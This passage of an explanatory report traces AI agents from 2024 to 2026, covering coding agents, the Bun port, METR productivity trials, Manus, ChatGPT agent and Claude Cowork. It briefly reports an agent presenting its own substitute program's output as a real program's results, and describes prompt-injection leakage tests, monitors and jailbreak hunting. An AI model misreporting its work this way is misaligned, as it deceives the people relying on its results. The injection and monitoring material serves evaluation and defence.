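| Supervision | The programmer can watch and interrupt | The programmer reviews the result |
| Several tasks at once | Agents in the same folder can interfere with each other | Each task has its own sandbox |
| Network access | Depends on the machine and the agent's settings | None during a Codex task at first; optional from June 2025 |

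A terminal agent has access to the project as the programmer left it, including unfinished changes and any local test database, but a bad command can damage any of these. A cloud agent can do less harm because it works on a copy in a sandbox, but it can use only what is in that copy. If the project's tests don't run in the sandbox, the agent loses its main way of checking its work. OpenAI therefore advised programmers to make the sandbox resemble their own set-up and to describe the project's commands and conventions in a file named AGENTS.md.

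OpenAI acknowledged that handing work to a remote agent took longer than editing interactively, but a ten-minute wait matters less when the programmer is busy with something else. Its own engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs, such as renaming things and writing tests, because those jobs would otherwise have interrupted more important work.

The two designs soon began to merge. OpenAI predicted this when it launched Codex, and in the same month Anthropic made its terminal agent able to work in the background on GitHub's computers.

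### Why code suited agents early

Tests immediately show an agent its mistakes. Anthropic described how the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 fixed one bug in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of bugs from Python projects. The model wrote a script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code and reran the script to check the fix. It submitted its solution after 12 steps, and the solution passed the benchmark's tests. Some other tasks took more than 100 turns. The model corrected itself more often than older models did, and it tried different solutions instead of repeating one mistake, a common failure of the 2023 agents.

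An agent that writes a letter or plans a trip can reread its work, but it has no program that checks within seconds whether the work is right.

Tests can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind the cloud version of Codex. According to OpenAI, the training taught the model to run tests repeatedly until they passed, and also aimed to make its code resemble human style and follow instructions precisely. Tests alone can't reward those last two qualities, and OpenAI didn't explain how it scored them.

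Code that passes tests may still need work before a maintainer can accept it. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, real issues from large open-source projects, and the agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them (±19 points). METR manually reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed changes, and a maintainer could have accepted none of them without further work. Becker and colleagues, also at METR, describe the typical gaps as missing documentation, missing tests and violations of the project's style rules. A benchmark that only runs tests therefore overstates how much finished work an agent can deliver, and training only on tests does not reward a model for closing these gaps.

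Anthropic also had a commercial reason to start with code. Fortune (2026) reports that the company planned to develop strong coding ability first, because it would help models use tools, and to test products with technical customers before offering them more widely.

### How Claude Code began

Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer in an experimental division of Anthropic. The Pragmatic Engineer dates the prototype to about September 2024. When Cherny gave Claude access to a file system, it explored the files on its own to find what it needed. He called this "product overhang", meaning that the model already had an ability that no product used.

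Anthropic released a version to its own staff in November 2024. About 20% of its engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it. The team still debated whether to release the tool or keep it for internal use.

This account comes mainly from Cherny, and Anthropic's engineers were unusually likely to try a tool built on their own company's model. But the dates help explain the launch. Engineers adopted the tool three months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so the new model can't have been what first made it useful.

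When Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, it said it wanted to learn how programmers used Claude for coding so that it could improve future models. It also said that Claude Code had completed tasks in one pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes of manual work. These were the best cases in early testing, and Anthropic didn't say how often they occurred. On launch day, Willison warned that a long session could cost several dollars.

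### The models and their scores

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code. Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI* gives the model's score on SWE-bench Verified as 62.3%, while Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* gives 70.3%. Both scores are correct, but they are for different set-ups, which Anthropic explained in an appendix that Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reproduces.

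| Set-up | Issues counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, simple harness | All 500, including 11 that counted as failures because they didn't run on Anthropic's computers | 62.3% |
| One attempt, simple harness | The 489 that ran | 63.7% |
| Several attempts, then a choice among them | The 489 that ran | 70.3% |

The simple harness gave the model a command shell, a tool for editing files and a tool for writing down plans. The model chose which commands to run and which files to edit in a single session.

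For the higher score, Anthropic had the model attempt each issue several times in parallel. It discarded every patch that broke the project's existing tests, used a separate scoring model to rank the rest, and submitted the best one. This added 6.6 points on the same 489 issues. The other 1.4 points of the difference came from leaving out the 11 issues. A Claude Code user got one attempt per request, so 62.3% was closer to what they could expect.

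Companies commonly left out issues that didn't run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 issues, and that Anthropic later fixed the problem and used all 500. OpenAI also left out 23 issues when it tested codex-1. Differences of a point or two between companies' scores are therefore hard to interpret.

OpenAI built codex-1 by training its reasoning model o3 further for software engineering. It says codex-1 consistently produced cleaner patches than o3, which matters to reviewers. As evidence, it showed both models' fixes for a bug in astropy, an astronomy library, but one chosen example can't show that the difference was consistent. OpenAI also trained a version of the smaller o4-mini for Codex CLI, where a programmer waits for each answer, so speed matters more.

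### What later versions could do unattended

Claude Code became generally available together with the Claude 4 models. According to Anthropic, the new models could use tools while reasoning, run several tools in parallel and save important facts in files. Claude Code could now run background tasks through GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs on GitHub's computers, so the programmer no longer had to keep a terminal open. It also showed its edits in two widely used code editors.

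By the end of 2025, according to OpenAI, teams could also start the cloud version of Codex from their own scripts and have it repair code that had failed a project's automatic checks. With this set-up, a failed check can start the agent without anyone typing a request. By then, OpenAI had moved its coding models into the GPT-5 family. It recommended GPT-5.2-Codex for work across a whole repository (all of a project's files) but didn't say how long the model could work alone.

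Google's Antigravity, provisionally dated to November 2025, is a code editor built around agents, while Claude Code started in the terminal and added support for editors later.

By June 2026, agents at Anthropic were reviewing code unattended as well as writing it. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude reviewed proposed changes and a person gave the final approval. Other agents ran automatically to improve the company's code and, on a schedule, to look for security flaws.

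| Product and date | Unattended work that it added |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Feb 2025 | A series of edits and test runs in an open terminal |
| Codex in the cloud, May 2025 | Several tasks in parallel, usually up to 30 minutes each |
| Claude Code at general availability | Background tasks on GitHub's computers |
| Codex, end of 2025 | Repairs that start when an automatic check fails |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Scheduled maintenance, and workflows in which dozens of agents work for days |

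The companies changed models and harnesses together, so this sequence doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's models, for example, advanced from Claude 4 through Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 over the same period. The multi-day work in the last row of the table depends heavily on the harness, because a single conversation can't hold it all.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a workflow. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Claude Code runs on Bun. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works for Anthropic. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

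Bun was written in 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig. In Zig, programmers must release each piece of memory exactly once, and Bun had a long list of leaks and crashes where someone had forgotten to or had done it twice. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining errors before the program can run. Sumner had ruled out a port because he thought it would take three engineers about a year, during which Bun's users would see no improvements.

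Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Another group of agents then worked out how long the memory for each data field in the program had to remain available. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. Each was a loop in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for errors, and another applied their corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent noticed that the program would have released the same memory twice. The code handed the memory to another library to release later, but Rust would also have released it automatically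 at the end of the block.

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one folder, and some ran commands that temporarily removed or discarded other agents' uncommitted work. Sumner banned those commands and split the work across four copies of the project, each with 16 agents. At their peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines per minute, though none of the code worked yet.

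Further workflows fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full run of the automatic checks, 23 test files were failing, down from 972. Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. He says the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. When he saw the same fault recur, he changed the instructions in the loop instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, some agents wrote long comments to justify awkward workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The agents worked on individual pieces of code for long stretches without help, but a person who knew the program thoroughly supervised the process.

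The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's API prices. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and reread 72 billion tokens of stored context, about 100 for each token written. Fortune describes the port as Cherny's main example when he tells companies to compare Claude Code's cost with an engineer's pay instead of a $20 subscription. By Sumner's estimate, the port cost much less than employing three engineers for a year. But the $165,000 excludes his own time and the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review. Nobody can check how long the engineers would have taken.

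The port was also unusually well suited to agents. They could use the old program as an exact specification for the new one. Bun's tests contain more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript instead of Zig, they worked on both versions unchanged. Few projects have either advantage, and agents building a new feature have no old version to copy.

Even these tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, but Rust's equivalent is left out of the version users receive, along with any code inside it. One of these checks contained a necessary step, so a feature for updating web pages during development broke for users but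 still worked in the programmers' own version.

Despite these regressions, the new version fixes 128 bugs by Sumner's count. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. About 4% of the new code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly.

Sumner also says that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. In July, Willison found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than the latest official release. This supports the claim that Anthropic had put the port into use, but it doesn't show how good the code is.

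### Did AI tools make programmers faster?

Becker and colleagues ran the best-known controlled test of this question between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The participants had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Domenic Denicola, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

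Each participant listed tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, participants could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

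The trial measured the relative change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, after adjustment for task difficulty (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Almost everyone had expected AI to save time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
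| Participants' forecast | −24% |
| Participants' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but participants afterward believed it had taken 80. This is a good reason to distrust programmers' own reports of how much time an agent saves them.

In the screen recordings, participants using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait, and review the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They also knew things about their projects that the AI couldn't use because nobody had written them down. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues consider these explanations for the slowdown tentative because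 the trial was too small to test them separately.

The result doesn't carry over easily to beginners, new projects or unfamiliar code, where programmers have less knowledge to rely on. It also provides little evidence about Claude Code or Codex, because most participants worked interactively in an editor, even though Cursor included an agent. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, but lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, since participants with earlier Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount.

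METR began a second study in August 2025, when terminal agents were becoming common. It included 10 of the original participants and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning participants, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
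| New participants, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero. METR still believes AI tools probably saved more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants told it, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back certain tasks because the coin toss might rule out AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out tasks like these, where AI would save 90% of the time, makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers even less willing to work without AI.

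Agents also made working time harder to measure. While an agent was busy, participants often switched to another task, and it was unclear how much of the wait to count. Some participants did different work when they had AI, such as writing more documentation. Others never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, but these last problems could distort them in either direction.

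No alternative method solves all of these problems. METR could assign each participant, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but then even more enthusiasts would refuse to join. It could also set fixed tasks, but these would be less like participants' real work.

METR (2026) also used records of actual use to estimate the time saved. It collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR regards them as a loose upper limit and thinks the true gain is substantially lower.

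One difficulty with such estimates is that people take on different work when AI makes it easier. For example, a researcher might have AI quickly build an interactive dashboard for their data (METR, 2026). If they would never have built one by hand, the hours "saved" are a poor measure of how much more useful work they got done. For this reason, when METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Those answers are still self-reports, which were off by about 39 percentage points in the 2025 trial.

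## How did Manus and ChatGPT agent combine these abilities in one product?

Manus and ChatGPT agent each gave one agent its own computer, with a web browser, a command line and file storage, so it could use the result from one tool in another without the user's help. The start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 as a harness around other companies' models. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which ran on a new OpenAI model. Neither could do much professional work well enough to sell. On a benchmark of real freelance projects in October 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably and ChatGPT agent completed 1.3%. By July 2026, the best model on the benchmark had reached 15.8%.

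### Why one agent needs several tools

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains why the company merged two earlier agents, Operator and deep research. Operator could click and type on websites, but it couldn't analyse a subject in depth or write a detailed report. Deep research could do both, but it couldn't log in to a site or use the site's controls to narrow the results. Users also had to choose between the two, and OpenAI found that many of the requests they gave Operator suited deep research better.

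Suppose a user wants a slide deck that compares three competitors' prices, and one competitor shows its prices only to registered customers. Deep research could read the two public sites but not the third. Operator could open the third once the user logged in, but it was poor at writing up the comparison. Someone with both products would have had to copy the prices from one to the other and then make the slides. ChatGPT agent could read the public sites, let the user take over the browser to log in, download the third price list, use a short program to combine the figures, and produce the slides.

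The agent can combine a browser and a command line because its computer keeps files and open pages between steps. It can download a file in the browser, process it with a typed command, and open the result in the browser to check it. The agent can also pick the tool that suits each step. For example, fetching a page as text avoids the copying errors Operator made when reading from screenshots.

### Manus and the models behind it

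Manus launched on 6 March 2025 (Cheng, 2025, *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek*) to a limited number of invited users. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes a typical task in which a user asks for a sortable spreadsheet of 100 sneakers. Manus divides the task into steps, visits websites, extracts the prices, puts the product details into a common format and writes a data file. The user gets the file along with an answer in the chat.

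Yichao Ji, co-founder and chief scientist of Manus, called the product "truly autonomous". An early user described it more modestly to Fortune (2025), saying that it wrote a task list, worked through it, fixed problems on the way and asked questions when it needed new instructions. Amazon (2025), whose cloud service runs Manus, calls it the world's first fully autonomous AI agent. That claim is hard to defend because Devin, Operator and two deep research agents were already available.

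Butterfly Effect built Manus on other companies' models rather than building its own large model. Four days after the launch, Ji wrote on X that Manus used Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, meaning versions trained a little further for a particular purpose. Ji's statement is the best evidence of which models Manus used, but it doesn't show how much of Manus's ability came from Butterfly Effect's own work. Sacra mentions only one model, Claude, and the company's own methods for managing prompts and memory. Building on existing models was much cheaper than training a new one, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Chinese media put Butterfly Effect's total funding at the time at just over $10 million.

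Manus's main technical claim was that it had beaten OpenAI at all three levels of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and tools. *Manus AI Statistics and Facts (2025)* (Flensted, 2025) gives its scores as 86.5%, 70.1% and 57.7%. These are higher than the single-attempt scores of OpenAI's deep research at every level, though by only one point at Level 2. Deep research's consensus scores, based on 64 attempts per question, were higher than Manus's at Levels 2 and 3.

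The scores are also uncertain. Flensted credits them to Meta AI and Hugging Face, but Cheng, reporting on launch day, attributes the claim to Manus. The company released no detailed paper, code or model weights, so outsiders could not repeat the test under the same conditions. Manus may also have found some of GAIA's leaked answers while browsing.

Early users disagreed about Manus. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, praised the quality of its results but found it slower than OpenAI's deep research. Others complained that it got facts wrong and that it crashed before finishing, probably because the company was short of computing power. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". According to Sacra, version 1.5 cut the average task time from 15 minutes to under four in October 2025.

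### ChatGPT agent's tools

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places ChatGPT agent's model in the same family as o3, the reasoning model behind deep research and the later version of Operator. ChatGPT agent's model decided which tool to use at each step.

| Tool | What the agent did with it | Limits at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Visual browser | Clicked and typed on websites designed for people | The user had to log in, and had to keep watching on sensitive sites |
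| Text browser | Read large amounts of text | — |
| Terminal | Ran code, analysed data, made slides and spreadsheets | Could download only images and certain datasets |
| Connectors | Looked things up in the user's apps, such as Gmail and Google Drive | Could read but not act |

The agent could read a user's calendar through a connector to find a free afternoon, but to add a meeting it had to open the calendar's website after the user logged in. Users could interrupt a task to change the request or ask for a progress report, and the agent continued without losing its earlier work. They could also schedule a finished task to repeat, such as a report every Monday. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month, and other paying users got 40.

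OpenAI described the slideshow feature as a beta. The slides could look rudimentary, and the exported PowerPoint file sometimes differed from what the user saw on screen.

### What the launch scores measured

| Benchmark | What it tests | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 41.6% | Deep research: 26.6% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 68.9% | Deep research: 51.5% |
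| SpreadsheetBench | Editing real spreadsheets | 45.5% | Copilot in Excel: 20.0%; people: 71.3% |

The spreadsheet results show most clearly how much the tools matter. ChatGPT agent scored 35.3% when it couldn't edit the spreadsheet file directly, and ten points higher when it could. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.3% with the same spreadsheet software. Microsoft's Copilot was tested in Excel on Windows, while OpenAI used the free program LibreOffice on a Mac. This difference probably didn't favour OpenAI, because GPT-4o did slightly worse in LibreOffice than in Excel. All these scores come from the more lenient of the benchmark's two grading methods. Even so, ChatGPT agent scored almost 26 points lower than people.

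The agent could sometimes find the answers to Humanity's Last Exam online. OpenAI blocked sites where this had happened before and had another model check everything the agent's tools returned. Attempts that model flagged as suspicious counted as wrong. The agent's score rose to 44.4% when it ran up to eight attempts at once and submitted the one it was most confident in.

ChatGPT agent also solved 27.4% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. OpenAI said this was far ahead of its earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. But the agent had a browser and a terminal, while the earlier models could only run Python code, so the gain doesn't show that the model had become better at mathematics. OpenAI also had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 problems.

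ChatGPT agent had more tools than o3 but scored worse on two tests of factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 91.4% right, compared with 95.4% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI says some of the apparent errors were flaws in the answer key, which the agent uncovered because it researched more thoroughly. On questions about people, it answered wrongly 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for o3.

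OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on office tasks, such as analysing the competition among urgent-care clinics, using a benchmark it had built itself. It reported that experts judged the agent's work at least as good as a skilled person's in roughly half the cases.

### Private data and prompt injection

Combining the tools also made a successful prompt injection more dangerous. Unlike Operator, ChatGPT agent could read the user's email and files through connectors, so an attacker had more to steal. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent was riskier overall than Operator.

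The model wasn't consistently better than its predecessor at resisting such attacks. The table shows how often each one behaved safely in OpenAI's tests.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 75% |
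| Refusing high-stakes financial actions | 89% | 98% |

The first three results come from deliberately difficult attacks and measure the model without the other protections around it. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on the harness. Monitors looked for attacks, the limits on the terminal blocked one way to send data out, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so an attacker couldn't extract its contents. The agent also asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every test that involved completing a payment.

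### Why OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the product as High. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the company argued that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single improvement looking important.

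The agent's ability to combine sources was part of the concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that didn't require several sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten questions that mainly called for a thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3.

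Other tests showed clear weaknesses. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but it was better at answering questions than at carrying out actions. They also found incorrect details that could make someone with some experience lose months of work. In a SecureBio test, the agent couldn't install a biological design program, so it wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real program's results.

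The evidence was therefore mixed. OpenAI's precaution is easiest to defend on the grounds that wrongly treating the model as High would give some biologists unhelpful refusals, while the model could contribute to many deaths if OpenAI wrongly treated it as safe.

OpenAI added several safeguards:

- **Refusals.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could also serve harmful purposes. On difficult prompts from biosafety experts, it responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini.
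- **Monitoring.** A fast program checked all of the agent's traffic for biology and passed what it found to a reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the response. On difficult test cases, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, but more than a third of what it flagged was acceptable.
- **Enforcement.** OpenAI could ban users who tried to create a biological threat and, in extreme cases, tell the police. It also invited selected researchers to look for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the protections across many questions.
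- **Trusted access.** OpenAI was preparing a less restricted version for vetted biodefence and life-science organisations. It would still refuse to help with weapons.

### The Remote Labor Index

The benchmarks OpenAI used mostly consist of short questions or well-defined office tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could deliver complete freelance projects. Most of the 240 projects are past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. They cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

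Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. An agent gets only the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of accepted projects is the "automation rate". Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

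Manus came first in October 2025 with 2.5%, ahead of Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with 2.1%. ChatGPT agent got 1.3%, only three projects fewer than Manus, a difference that could easily be chance. Evaluators also compared pairs of agents' work on the same project, which uses more of the evidence because it counts projects where neither agent's work was acceptable. The ratings from these comparisons imply Manus's work would beat ChatGPT agent's about 58% of the time. A small company's harness around other developers' models was therefore at least competitive with OpenAI's specially built agent. This is better evidence than Manus's own GAIA claim because outsiders ran the test.

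Evaluators marked 45.6% of all the agents' submissions as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In other projects, a house changed its appearance between views. The successful projects were mostly audio editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

These results help explain how ChatGPT agent could match skilled people on half of OpenAI's office tasks and still fail almost every freelance project. Many of the projects required video, 3D models or drawings, and the agents couldn't reliably check such work for mistakes. More tools didn't always help. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects from a command line but only 0.8% when it operated a screen, though the difference is again just two projects.

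Scores have since risen quickly. The table comes from a July 2026 copy of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 1.25% |
| Manus 1.0 and Manus 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder initially reported 16.1% for Fable 5. Manus 1.5 was much faster than the first version but no more successful on these projects.

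Better models probably explain much of the increase, but the test conditions also changed. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI with an added tool for operating the screen. They had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it. The budget rose from $30 per project in the original tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Nobody has published scores for ChatGPT agent or Manus under these new conditions, so the table overstates how far the models alone have advanced.

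None of the three Fable 5 projects that the Center for AI Safety shows as examples would satisfy a client. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked good, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. People still grade the projects because an AI judge often missed such problems and estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure.

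Longer projects weren't harder for the models. A skilled person can playtest a computer game quickly, but the agents couldn't. They did finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. The benchmark also leaves out work that requires talking to clients or colleagues. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can replace a whole profession.

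### Manus's sale to Meta and its reversal

On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for more than $2 billion, according to press reports. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta planned to keep the service running and bring its agents into Meta's products, including the Meta AI assistant. Butterfly Effect had already moved its headquarters and core team from China to Singapore.

The Chinese government objected to losing the technology. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that several regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026 and that the authorities stopped two of the co-founders from leaving China in March. On 27 April the country's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase, although Meta had already built some of the technology into its products. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order,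 signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. Tencent and other former shareholders then bought the company back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026).

The reversal also affected customers. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) warned some of them that the company would delete everything they had created since the day of Meta's announcement, and gave them until 23 August to back it up. Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

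Later that month, Manus released version 2.0 and Cue, an app for creating personal agents that book restaurants and make phone calls. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that Butterfly Effect then raised more than $500 million, and that earlier press reports valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. The company is also preparing products for China, where it had stopped offering its service before the sale.

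### What replaced ChatGPT agent

OpenAI also brought agent mode to its web browser, Atlas, which is provisionally dated to October 2025. In Atlas, the agent works in the user's browser instead of on a remote computer. Google's nearest equivalent is Gemini Agent, the main successor to Project Mariner.

OpenAI now labels ChatGPT agent's launch post "outdated" and points readers to newer products for "current agentic work and team workflows". These are probably ChatGPT Work (July 2026) for agentic work and workspace agents (April 2026) for team workflows, judging by the products' descriptions and dates.

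## How did coding agents become agents for office work?

People began using coding agents for work other than writing software, and developers then gave the same agents a simpler interface. Anthropic did this with Claude Cowork in January 2026, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT Work in July. The agents are better at producing a single document than at finishing a whole job. In a 2025 OpenAI test with complete instructions, experts judged 47.6% of the best model's work at least as good as a professional's. The best model in July 2026 met a similar standard on only 15.8% of the complete freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

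### Why a coding agent can do office work

Much office work consists of reading, changing and producing files, and a coding agent already has tools for all three. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives the example of making an expenses spreadsheet from a pile of screenshots. An agent can list the screenshots, read the date and amount in each, and run a short program that writes the rows and a formula for the total. It can tidy a downloads folder by reading the files, then renaming and moving them with ordinary commands. It can answer a question about sales by writing a database query, as a programmer would.

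In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) describes giving Cowork a folder of his blog drafts on launch day. He asked it to find the ones he had started in the last three months, check that he hadn't already published them on his site, and suggest which were closest to ready.

Claude first ran a terminal command that found 46 text files and web pages in the folder that had changed in the past 90 days. It then began reading them for their titles and topics, and searched Willison's site 44 times to see which had already appeared there. It recommended three drafts, giving the size of each file and a reason for each choice. The first was a long piece on common arguments about language models, which Claude described as needing only a final review.

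Willison called this a good response, but one of the three suggestions was wrong. He had already published those instructions in a software project's documentation and had never meant them for his blog. Claude's searches couldn't have shown this because they covered only his own site, as he had asked. The command also didn't quite match his request because it selected files by when they were last changed, so an old draft with a newly corrected typo would have counted as recent.

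A programmer might spot that second problem by reading the command, but most office workers wouldn't. Willison's task also had no tests like those that catch a coding agent's mistakes, so he had to find the wrong suggestion himself.

### Claude Cowork

Anthropic says it expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, but that they soon used it for almost everything else. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, its own marketing and data teams had also started using Claude Code instead of the chat interface to build tools and search data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, reports that people with no programming background used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. These anecdotes show a wide range of uses, but not how many people tried them or how often they worked.

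Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 for Mac users on the Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got it four days later, and Windows users got it on 10 February. The news site Claw Times reports that Cowork became generally available on 9 April, when Anthropic dropped the "research preview" label and added spending limits and other controls for companies.

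Willison concluded that Cowork was mostly Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a ready-made sandbox. The user chooses a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it. When Willison had Claude Code examine the Mac app, it found that Cowork starts a Linux virtual machine, which keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer. A programmer could have set this up by hand, but Cowork did it for its users, who didn't need to know what a sandbox was.

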